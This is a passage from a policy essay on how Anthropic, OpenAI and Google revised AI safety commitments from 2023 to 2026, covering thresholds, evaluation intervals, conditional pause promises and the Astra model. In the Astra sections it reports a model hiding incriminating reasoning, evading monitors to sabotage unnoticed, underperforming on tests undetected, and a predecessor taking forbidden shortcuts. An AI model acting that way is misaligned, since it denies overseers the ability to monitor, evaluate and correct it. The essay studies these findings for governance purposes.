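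The rule can still bind if it specifies in advance what happens when it is unclear whether the threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's 2025 policy did so by counting unresolved doubt as a crossing. Under the 2026 versions, the research threshold is met when the company determines that it is. METR's estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, neither establishes nor rules out a doubling. Under the old rule, Anthropic would have had to act as though the threshold had been crossed, but under the new one it can wait. The burden of proof shifted in the same way on the night before the Challenger launch, when Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the motor would fail.

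The old rule has a serious disadvantage when measurements are this poor. If reasonable analyses of the same data range from 1.1 to 2.9, a company could not have ruled out a doubling even when the true figure was 1.3, and would have had to treat the threshold as crossed long before there was much danger. That would be tolerable if crossing it only required better record-keeping, but very burdensome if it required a pause. A company could therefore attach light duties to the first serious doubt and reserve heavier ones for stronger evidence. The earlier thresholds that Anthropic considered adding would have allowed this.

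It would also help to fix the measurement method beforehand, since anyone who chooses it afterwards can largely determine the result. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that more frequent model releases can look like faster progress, and adjusts for this by filling in the gaps between releases. The choice of models matters too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at released models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument untenable.

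For example, Anthropic could name the index, the models and the baseline period, let METR calculate the result, and promise to treat the threshold as met once the central estimate passes 1.5. Such a commitment would be much closer to the FAA's rule for engine shutdowns, which airlines could dispute but not redefine.

Any such index would eventually stop working, because models outgrow benchmarks, as Claude Opus 4.6 outgrew Anthropic's earlier tests. The company would need to be able to replace the index, but it could promise to treat the threshold as met from the day the old index fails until the new one is ready. It would then have a reason to build the replacement early, and would gain nothing from losing the ability to measure the threshold.

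## When required tests and safeguards change

A capability threshold is of little use unless the company tests its models often and well enough to notice when one reaches it. Anthropic's 2023 policy required a round of evaluations every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its latest round had finished three days late. The new version of the policy, published at the same time, extended the interval to six months.

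### Three days late

Anthropic said that the extra days had helped its staff draw better performance from the models and so improve the evaluations, and that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. This is a good reason as far as it goes, because a hurried test usually makes a model look weaker than it is. In the same report, the company admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best one. If a model completes a dangerous task one time in five, a test with a single attempt will put its success rate at 20 percent, but an attacker who can try ten times has about an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

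But this is a reason to spend longer on each round, which Anthropic could have done by starting earlier. The company overran the interval by about 3 percent and responded by doubling it. It did not explain why it needed three more months when three more days had been enough to improve the tests.

The risk of a longer interval between tests depends on how much margin the tests leave. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective computing power, which counts better methods as if they were extra hardware, so that a model would trigger a warning while it was still well short of the threshold. Both versions of the policy also required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, so the time limit mattered mostly for gains from fine-tuning and better tools, which are harder to track.

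If such gains were equivalent to doubling computing power every three months, a model could improve twofold between tests under the old interval and fourfold under the new one, and the buffer would cover both. If they were equivalent to tripling it, the model could improve threefold under the old interval and ninefold under the new one, and under the new interval it could pass the threshold about a month before its next test.

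Anthropic also reported that it had not established the buffer in one domain because its techniques could not predict a model's future abilities precisely enough. It had relied instead on observation and rough forecasts. It considered the risk minimal while abilities were improving smoothly with scale, but said it might need proper predictions later. Dropping a numerical buffer that nobody can calculate is reasonable, and the obvious way to compensate is to test more often. But Anthropic decided in the same revision to test less often, and although either change might be harmless alone, each makes the other riskier.

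Anthropic treated the late tests as a breach. It disclosed them voluntarily, conceded that it had fallen short of the letter of its policy, and said it would track compliance better. It also concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. That conclusion partly reflected what it had learned, because rushed tests are worse, but the lesson justified a much smaller change than the one it made.

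### From set tests to a case for safety

Another lapse in the 2024 report looks more defensible. The old policy listed placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work by itself, and Anthropic used different ones without first amending the policy. It believed the new tasks were a stronger test of the same benchmark, work that takes an expert two to eight hours. If so, the company changed the tests but kept the standard, as calibration should. Its mistake was to rely on an ambiguity in the policy and clear it up afterwards.

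Anthropic's July 2026 policy goes much further by not specifying which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic writes that it can't give such detail in advance while AI is changing so fast, and instead asks for "arguments making a strong case for safety".

Requiring a company to argue that its model is safe could be more demanding than giving it a fixed list of tests. Under a fixed list, a model that stays below every limit counts as safe even if the tests were poor. A company that has to argue for safety must also explain why its tests would have revealed the danger, and it can't rely on tests that its models have outgrown. The techniques missing in 2024 would be a gap in such an argument, but a list that didn't mention them would have allowed the omission.

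The problem is that somebody has to decide whether the argument is good enough. If a policy names a test and a score, outsiders can tell when a model has exceeded that score, even if the company doesn't want them to, whereas they can only disagree with an argument. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Until they have that power, Anthropic is replacing a weak rule that could go against it with a better one that it mostly applies itself.

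Anthropic was more careful with its existing protections against biological weapons. These include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous requests, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. The July policy lets Anthropic change the specifics as long as the measures stay "equally or more robust".

### Insiders

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers its security had to stop. The standard for its more dangerous models required strong protection against theft of the model weights. At first, the only attackers it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May the company amended a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated insiders", whether or not a state had recruited them, and called the revision minor. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the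 standard.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, criticised the change soon after the release. Under the policy, anyone who had access to the systems that process the weights, or could request it, counted as sophisticated. Greenblatt pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees this covered, and suspected it might be a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that a company could protect itself well against criminals without also protecting against its own employees, because criminals often get in by taking over an employee's account.

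According to Greenblatt, Anthropic argued that stolen weights were a small part of the danger from amateurs trying to make biological weapons, and that the risks at its lower threshold for AI research didn't depend on theft. He replied that other people might steal a valuable model for their own reasons, and that the model could then spread widely.

Anthropic's argument does at least address the danger. Few would-be poisoners know anyone who works at an AI company, and protecting against a determined employee with legitimate access is expensive and slows down other employees. But the argument doesn't cover an insider who puts the weights online, where amateurs could find them. It also didn't depend on anything that happened after Anthropic wrote the standard in October 2024. The company could have made the same argument then, but made it seven months later, when the standard was about to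 apply.

The change weakened the requirement, but the actual protection may not have fallen. In October 2024 Anthropic had published a plan for meeting the standard that included several measures against insiders, such as requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights and staging mock attacks by employees. The footnote did not require Anthropic to abandon these measures. But the plan was explicitly non-binding, so after May 2025 the company could have dropped them without breaking its policy.

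The July 2026 version of the policy covers insiders again. In it, Anthropic recommends that developers whose models can automate AI research make sure that even malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, can't use the models to cause a catastrophe. This is one of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, not a promise about what it will do itself.

### A standard left blank

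In 2026, one of OpenAI's models reached a threshold for which the company had never written the required safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could cause severe harm in a new way, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

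A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's framework sets out security controls and examples of suitable safeguards for the High level. For the Critical level, it only requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

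Leaving the standard blank had some merit. In April 2025 nobody knew what a model like this would be able to do, and a detailed standard might have been out of date by the time it applied. Because the default was to halt, OpenAI had a reason to write the standard early. But OpenAI could write it whenever it liked, with whatever requirements it considered sufficient.

### Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI was already strengthening its research security after an incident that affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident did not involve Astra.

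OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the first measures. The company tested Astra in isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored every use of it as an agent. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required this slowdown.

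On 18 August the company announced that it would "evolve" the framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, and that a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to move to the new environments. If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm and are expected to stop the work if they can't. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored.

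By 1 September the company had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 percent on a benchmark for turning known flaws into attacks, but might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws discovered more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In separate tests run by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer. OpenAI changed the test for the right reason, since it distrusted the old result and the new test gave it firmer grounds for restricting itself.

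OpenAI then specified that the safeguards had to robustly prevent malicious users from obtaining attacks on critical systems from the model, and quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model took on its own. It released Astra two days later and at first limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

The evidence for the first safeguard is encouraging but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who tried ten such tricks would still have about a 59 percent chance that at least one worked, if the attempts were independent and there were no other safeguards. OpenAI also uses classifiers and stricter refusals for suspicious accounts, among other safeguards, but *Path to Astra* does not report how often an attack gets past all of them.

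For the second safeguard, OpenAI gave models extremely hard or impossible tasks with a forbidden shortcut available. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take the shortcut in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. But Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading the reasoning they write as they work, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over this reasoning than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating details. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed, and it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection.

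### Whether OpenAI kept its word

The framework contained several different demands, and OpenAI's record on them varies.

| What the 2025 framework contained | What OpenAI did | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development until it has specified Critical standards | Paused the Astra work that fell short of new controls and continued the rest | Unclear |
| Protect a Critical model during development | Added isolation and monitoring from August | Yes, once it suspected the danger |
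| Reduce the risk sufficiently before release | Judged on 1 September that it had | By its own judgement |
| An expectation of updating the framework before any model became Critical | Announced a rewrite in August and released Astra without it | No, but this was a forecast |

The first row depends on when the duty to halt began. In August, OpenAI had only failed to rule out that Astra was Critical, and its framework, unlike Anthropic's 2025 policy, did not treat a model as having crossed the threshold because of unresolved doubt. For models that OpenAI expected to reach Critical, the framework called for extreme caution and additional safeguards during development, but did not explicitly require a halt. If the duty began with the formal finding, OpenAI never had to halt, because it announced the finding and the safeguards together.

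If the duty began in August, OpenAI complied only if it had a complete standard by then. It evidently had security requirements, because it paused the work that didn't meet them. It did not publish its requirements for preventing misuse until September, but it may have written them earlier, and the framework required it only to specify the standard, not to publish it. OpenAI therefore probably complied with the wording, but the wording was so loose that it is hard to see what would have violated it, other than continuing as before.

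The second row has a limit too. OpenAI had already built Astra when tests showed what it might be able to do, and until then OpenAI had not monitored every use of the model with tools. If Astra had the ability for some weeks before August, OpenAI unknowingly developed a Critical model under lighter protections. Anthropic had intended its sixfold buffer to prevent this kind of surprise.

Astra's ability to evade monitoring bears on the third row. The framework lists undermining safeguards among the abilities OpenAI was still studying. If a High or Critical model has this ability or a tendency to use it, the suggested response is to make sure that the case for its safeguards still holds. OpenAI responded mostly with evidence about the tendency. Astra evaded the monitors when researchers told it to, and otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This argument is reasonable,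 but it makes the case for release depend heavily on Astra's good behaviour, which is harder to verify in a model that can hide its reasoning and underperform on purpose. The framework called these responses "potential", so OpenAI did not clearly break a promise here either.

Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders make the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees them. The expertise behind those judgements may have changed shortly before the judgements were needed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for each kind of risk all report to its head of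 safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in separate teams now cover the different kinds of risk, so they mainly dispute whether that still amounts to one team.

OpenAI's conduct over Astra does not look like erosion. It admitted the model had crossed the threshold, delayed its own research for weeks and added protections that used a good deal of computing power. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which had just said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the standard for Astra while the finished model was waiting for release. If it had written the standard a year earlier, outsiders could have compared the safeguards with one chosen before the company knew what meeting it would require.

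### The unfinished rewrite

By early December 2026, OpenAI had apparently still not published the new framework. The Frontier Governance Framework it published in May (OpenAI, 2026) is a separate document that explains how the company's practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It predates the Astra findings and describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of the company's approach.

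In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for justifying large training runs. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, as used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI described safety cases as a goal, doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as in those industries, and was still working on a framework to formalize the practice. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described OpenAI's safeguards at each stage from research to release.

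OpenAI thus seems to be moving the same way as Anthropic, from requirements fixed in advance towards arguments made case by case. Whether the rewrite is calibration will depend partly on what it would have required for Astra. If the new text would let OpenAI develop and release a model with Astra's abilities under weaker protection than Astra had, OpenAI would need evidence that such models are less dangerous than it thought in September.

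OpenAI has already shown on a small scale how to change a test without hiding the effect. In September, OpenAI (2026) noted in Astra's system card, the safety document that accompanies its release, that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and added Astra's results on the new versions. Readers can therefore see how Astra performs on the revised tests without guessing whether a different score reflects a different model.

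The delay also matters for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that improves itself, because the 2025 framework sets no Critical standard for these areas and gives the same instruction to halt. OpenAI could reuse some of Astra's protections there, such as isolation and monitoring, but a filter built to detect attacks on software won't detect a dangerous virus. Unless OpenAI writes those standards first, it will again have to decide what is safe enough when it already has a model it wants to release.

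## When the promise to stop depends on competitors

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the required safety procedures (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Version 3.0 of the policy dropped this central promise in February 2026. Anthropic now promises a delay only in certain situations, which depend on what its competitors are doing.

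### What replaced the promise

Anthropic's original promise to stop had an exception, which the company later widened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that in 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Under the second version of the policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, because doing so would add little risk. If it did, it would acknowledge how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to act.

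In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Whatever anyone else does, it plans to keep its existing protections against biological weapons, publish regular risk reports and grade itself on a list of safety goals. The recommendations are more demanding and include security that could keep state-level attackers from stealing the most dangerous models. Anthropic promises to work towards them, but it doesn't promise to wait until it meets them, except in the situations below.

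| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a model over its threshold for automated AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its protection is at least as good as theirs |
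| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises don't cover a close race in which one competitor is careless. They also apply only if Anthropic is confident that every serious rival meets the standard. If there were four rivals, each with an independent 80 percent chance of meeting it, the chance that all four did would be only about 41 percent. In April, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, but it did not promise to.

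The new policy also has rules for arguments about marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds given the risks that others already pose. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models are dangerous in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. If it goes ahead partly because its share of the risk is small, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

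### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic's reasoning has four steps:

1. What matters to society is the total risk from everyone's AI.
2. If one company stopped, others would continue.
3. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the company that had stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others.
4. So a company that stopped alone could make the world less safe.

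Anthropic wrote in February that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

It is hard to dispute that the total risk matters most, since a pandemic would do the same harm whichever company's model had helped to start it. But a single company may add a lot to that total. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of losing control of a model and causing a catastrophe. Together they pose a risk of about 9.6 percent. A sixth developer with the same chance raises the total to about 11.4 percent. It adds 1.8 percentage points, nearly the 2 points it would add if it were the only developer.

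Marginal risk is much smaller when one model can substitute for another. If six companies each offer a model that will help a poisoner, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change nothing, because he would use another. Each company's marginal risk is then zero, even though together they create the whole danger. The argument from marginal risk is therefore more convincing for misuse that other models already allow than for a company's own model escaping control, but even for misuse it can't justify all six companies' decisions at once.

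Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, thinks others would continue if one company paused. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Williams and Freund think a pause might also have changed what others did, because it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Karnofsky answers that there is a wide "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its model is safe but can't show that it is dangerous either. When he wrote, Anthropic had been in that position over biological weapons for nine months, despite paying for a large trial. He expects that stopping in the grey zone would look like a false alarm. That is a good reason not to stop on weak evidence, but it matters less if the evidence of danger becomes strong, and he accepts that stopping alone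 might one day be the best way to warn others.

The third step, about who sets the pace, depends on how much a company loses by falling behind. A company that stops could still study the models it has, though some dangers may appear only in more capable ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a responsible company encourages others to copy its good practices, and he adds in a note to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead. A careful company might also give up its safeguards to keep up. It would then be little more careful than its rivals, and there would be less reason to want it in front.

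A comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrates the conclusion with numbers. Suppose things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI, and 60 percent if someone else does. If Anthropic were otherwise certain to build it first, stopping would double the risk of disaster from 20 to 40 percent.

Suppose that stopping might also persuade everyone to slow down, which would cut the risk to 5 percent. Anthropic should then stop only if the chance of persuading the others is more than about 57 percent. But if Anthropic has only a one-in-three chance of being first, the risk if it continues is about 33 percent, and a 19 percent chance of persuading the others is enough to justify stopping. Anthropic's argument is therefore weaker in a close race than it sounds, because a company that may well not be first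 gives up less by stopping.

### Evidence of danger or cost of restraint

A competitor's actions can sometimes be evidence about danger. Suppose a rival releases a model without filters, criminals try to make a weapon with it, and investigators find that it gave them no useful help. Anthropic could reasonably raise its threshold in response to that finding.

A rival's release usually means only that criminals can get help elsewhere, so Anthropic's filters protect the public less than they did. This is a good reason to ask whether the filters are still worth keeping, but it isn't evidence that the danger is smaller, and in fact the danger has grown. If a rival simply wins customers while Anthropic waits, Anthropic loses more business by waiting, but the danger is the same. Lowering protection for either reason is therefore erosion in the strict sense, though it may still be the right decision.

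Anthropic gave three reasons for the change in its February announcement: ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards at the higher levels that one company could hardly achieve alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which describes the security needed to stop the most capable states as "currently not possible". This is real evidence about whether the safeguards were feasible, but under the old policy a company that couldn't build them was supposed to stop, which a company can always do. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build them in time without pausing, perhaps for years. The evidence therefore shows that keeping the promise would have required an extreme sacrifice, not that it was impossible.

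Karnofsky argues more convincingly that the promise was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, which would set it back badly and, he thought, bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models weren't capable enough or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he wanted it to be able to report a danger without punishing itself. Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met the research threshold fits his prediction that honesty would become easier. Still, the company could have dealt with the pressure by letting outsiders judge the models and safeguards.

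### When conditional promises work

A promise that depends on what competitors do can be better than an unconditional one. Suppose companies A and B can each either race or hold back until their safeguards are ready. Higher numbers mean a better result for that company.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

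A and B each get more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 1, though each would get 3 if both held back. If A promises to hold back no matter what, B races and A gets nothing. But suppose each promises to hold back as long as the other does, and each can see at once what the other is doing. Neither can then get ahead by racing, because the other would race too. They will either both hold back or both race, and both prefer to hold back.

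This works only if they can check. If B can race in secret, it can make the promise and still hope for 4. Suppose A has a chance q of finding out in time and racing too, which leaves B with 1. By cheating, B can expect:

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4 = 4 − 3q

This is less than 3 only if q is more than one third, so B will keep its word only if A has more than a one-in-three chance of catching it. If racing alone were worth 10 because the winner would take most of the market, that chance would have to exceed 78 percent.

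Outsiders can test a model once a company has released it, but they can't see most of what happens in training or how well the company guards the weights. Companies can therefore check competitors' promises about releases more easily than promises about development. Fudan University describes a proposal for laboratories in several countries to pause together, subject to effective verification. Anthropic concedes that it will often have too little information to tell whether its scenarios apply.

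A company's default matters when it can't be sure what its rivals are doing. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and allow itself to lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. If A and B each hold back until they have strong evidence that the other is racing, they start with 3 each. If each races until it has strong evidence that the other is holding back, they start with 1 each and may never get that evidence. Starting from weaker safeguards is probably the most serious weakness of version 3.0. Anthropic hopes that companies will invest in showing one another how safe they are, which would help, but one company would still have to act before the others.

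Karnofsky doesn't think that today's competition resembles a prisoner's dilemma, the standard name for a game like the one in the table. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated may prefer a race over joint restraint, and no promise from A will persuade it to hold back. But at least some people at rival companies seem to want joint restraint. Willison reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Their signatures don't bind their companies, but they are evidence that the table describes part of the industry.

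### Whether the promise had been unconditional

Karnofsky argues that Anthropic never bound itself as tightly as people thought, because it could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. METR had recommended such an escape clause in its original proposal. Karnofsky also says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of the scheme, which he hoped would push companies to build safeguards and give regulators something to copy. But he concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic is responsible for this.

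Critics think the company actively assured people that its policy was binding, rather than just leaving that impression. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which someone complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the sentence about pausing. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. After the policy changed, Hubinger explained that he had meant only that it specified the conditions for pausing, not that those conditions would never change.

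The right to revise the policy is a weak defence, because a parliament's power to repeal laws doesn't make them suggestions. The exception is a better defence, though it covers less than Karnofsky implies. In 2023 it applied only to an extreme emergency, so the promise was close to unconditional. The second version made the promise depend on competitors, but Anthropic expected to use the exception only when the risk it added was small. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is now willing to reach a dangerous threshold first, when the added risk may not be small. On balance, Anthropic made a real promise with limited exceptions and withdrew it in February.

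Hardly anyone in this dispute thinks Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but he wants people to hold Anthropic accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance, but thinks the company has made future promises harder to believe, including its own.

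Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to accept it. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept the wording and invoked the exception later, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. They think dropping the promise openly and publishing more about the risks was better than either. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the extra reporting, and they argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation.

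Anthropic changed its rule before breaking it, as a legislature should, and explained why. The early timing is only partly reassuring, because according to Karnofsky, the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the upper thresholds within two years. The promise wasn't yet delaying anything, but they could foresee that it would soon be hard to keep.

### OpenAI's clause and Google's pledge

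OpenAI also makes an exception for careless competitors, but a narrower one. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, it may weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It first has to confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

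This clause holds OpenAI to the strict requirement until a rival has actually released a model, not merely started to catch up, and outsiders can check whether a release took place. But safeguards "stronger than the other developer's" could still be weak if the other developer has none. If every company adopted the clause, one careless release could let them all reduce their safeguards to just above the weakest developer's. Each might argue that its own step added almost no risk, like the six companies whose models could each replace the others. Outsiders should therefore ask what would happen if every developer took the same step.

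Google DeepMind adopted a broader condition than Anthropic's a year earlier. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described certain protections as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic drew more criticism, partly because it had promised more.

In the same month, February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a list of applications it had promised not to pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. It had published the list in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage. In a post about the new principles, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global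 competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

Google's pledge named a kind of work the company refused to do. It contained no capability threshold or estimate of risk, so no test could have shown that the limit was in the wrong place. Someone who supported the pledge in order to save lives might still change their mind if AI weapons turned out to kill fewer civilians, or if democracies could not defend themselves without them. But competition by itself shows only that refusing now has greater disadvantages. Someone who thinks it wrong for a company like Google to build weapons will not think it less wrong because a company in another country builds them. Google gave up a norm, and calling the change an update to fit new circumstances would hide that.

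### The delays of autumn 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in autumn 2026, though neither had promised to stop in the circumstances it faced. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. To change the conditions that had allowed this, OpenAI resumed its frontier training without live internet access.

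On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not responding to an incident. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

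Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not expect any frontier company to slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. The delay doesn't contradict him, since Anthropic presented it as a choice rather than something its policy required. His supporters can fairly say that the company acted cautiously without needing a promise to make it do so.

But the delay also weakens the case for dropping the promise. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic accepted the delay without any guarantee that its rivals would wait. It evidently didn't think that every delay by one company leaves the least careful developers to shape the future, so it could have kept a promise to stop for a limited time.

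It is also hard to tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed to the rise, but investors did not regard the delay as a disaster.

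Six weeks is also far less than the old promise might have required. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could have to pause for years to achieve security against state-backed thieves, and the company now expects to build models at the level that would have required that security. It is doubtful that Anthropic would have paused for that long. If it would not have, the public lost a promise that Anthropic would probably have rewritten under pressure, and gained a short delay that actually happened. This is a reasonable defence of the February change, but it depends on a guess about what Anthropic would have done.

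Amodei says that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress, but he hasn't published a standard for being satisfied. If the company starts training in January with security that outsiders consider poor, they can criticise its judgement but can't say that it has broken its word. The autumn was also a fairly easy test, since OpenAI had just stopped for a while too. A harder test would be whether Anthropic waits while a close rival races ahead. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts its own interests, and sometimes doesn't.

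Anthropic could turn some of this restraint into promises that don't depend on anyone else. Williams and Freund suggested that it commit to a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, and the recent transfers suggest that it could. It could also promise a fixed delay whenever a model crosses a threshold before the recommended safeguards are ready. If the delay were shorter than the company's usual lead, a careless rival would gain little from it. Lotz (2026) describes the closest rule so far in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. The delay is fixed and applies whatever competitors do, but Amodei calls the rule an experiment.

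## Procedures that let a commitment learn without weakening it

Anthropic's 14-day rule is voluntary, so the company can shorten or drop it at any time. A second rule governing when the first may change would make that harder. Legislators, diplomats and medical researchers have written such rules, and AI companies and their regulators have begun to do so.

### Looser limits for polluters

In the United States, a factory or sewage works that discharges waste into a river needs a permit that limits how much of each pollutant it may release. Since 1987, the anti-backsliding rule in section 402(o) of the Clean Water Act has generally forbidden regulators to replace a permit's limits with looser ones.

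The U.S. Code (2018) lists exceptions to the rule. One lets a regulator loosen a limit because of information that was unavailable when it issued the permit, but only if that information would have justified a looser limit at the time. A factory therefore can't revive an argument it could have made at the start. Revised regulations, guidance and test methods don't count as new information, so a regulator can't use this exception just because it now measures pollution differently. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to stop requiring protection against sophisticated insiders would probably have failed this test, because Anthropic didn't base its argument on anything it had learned since writing the requirement.

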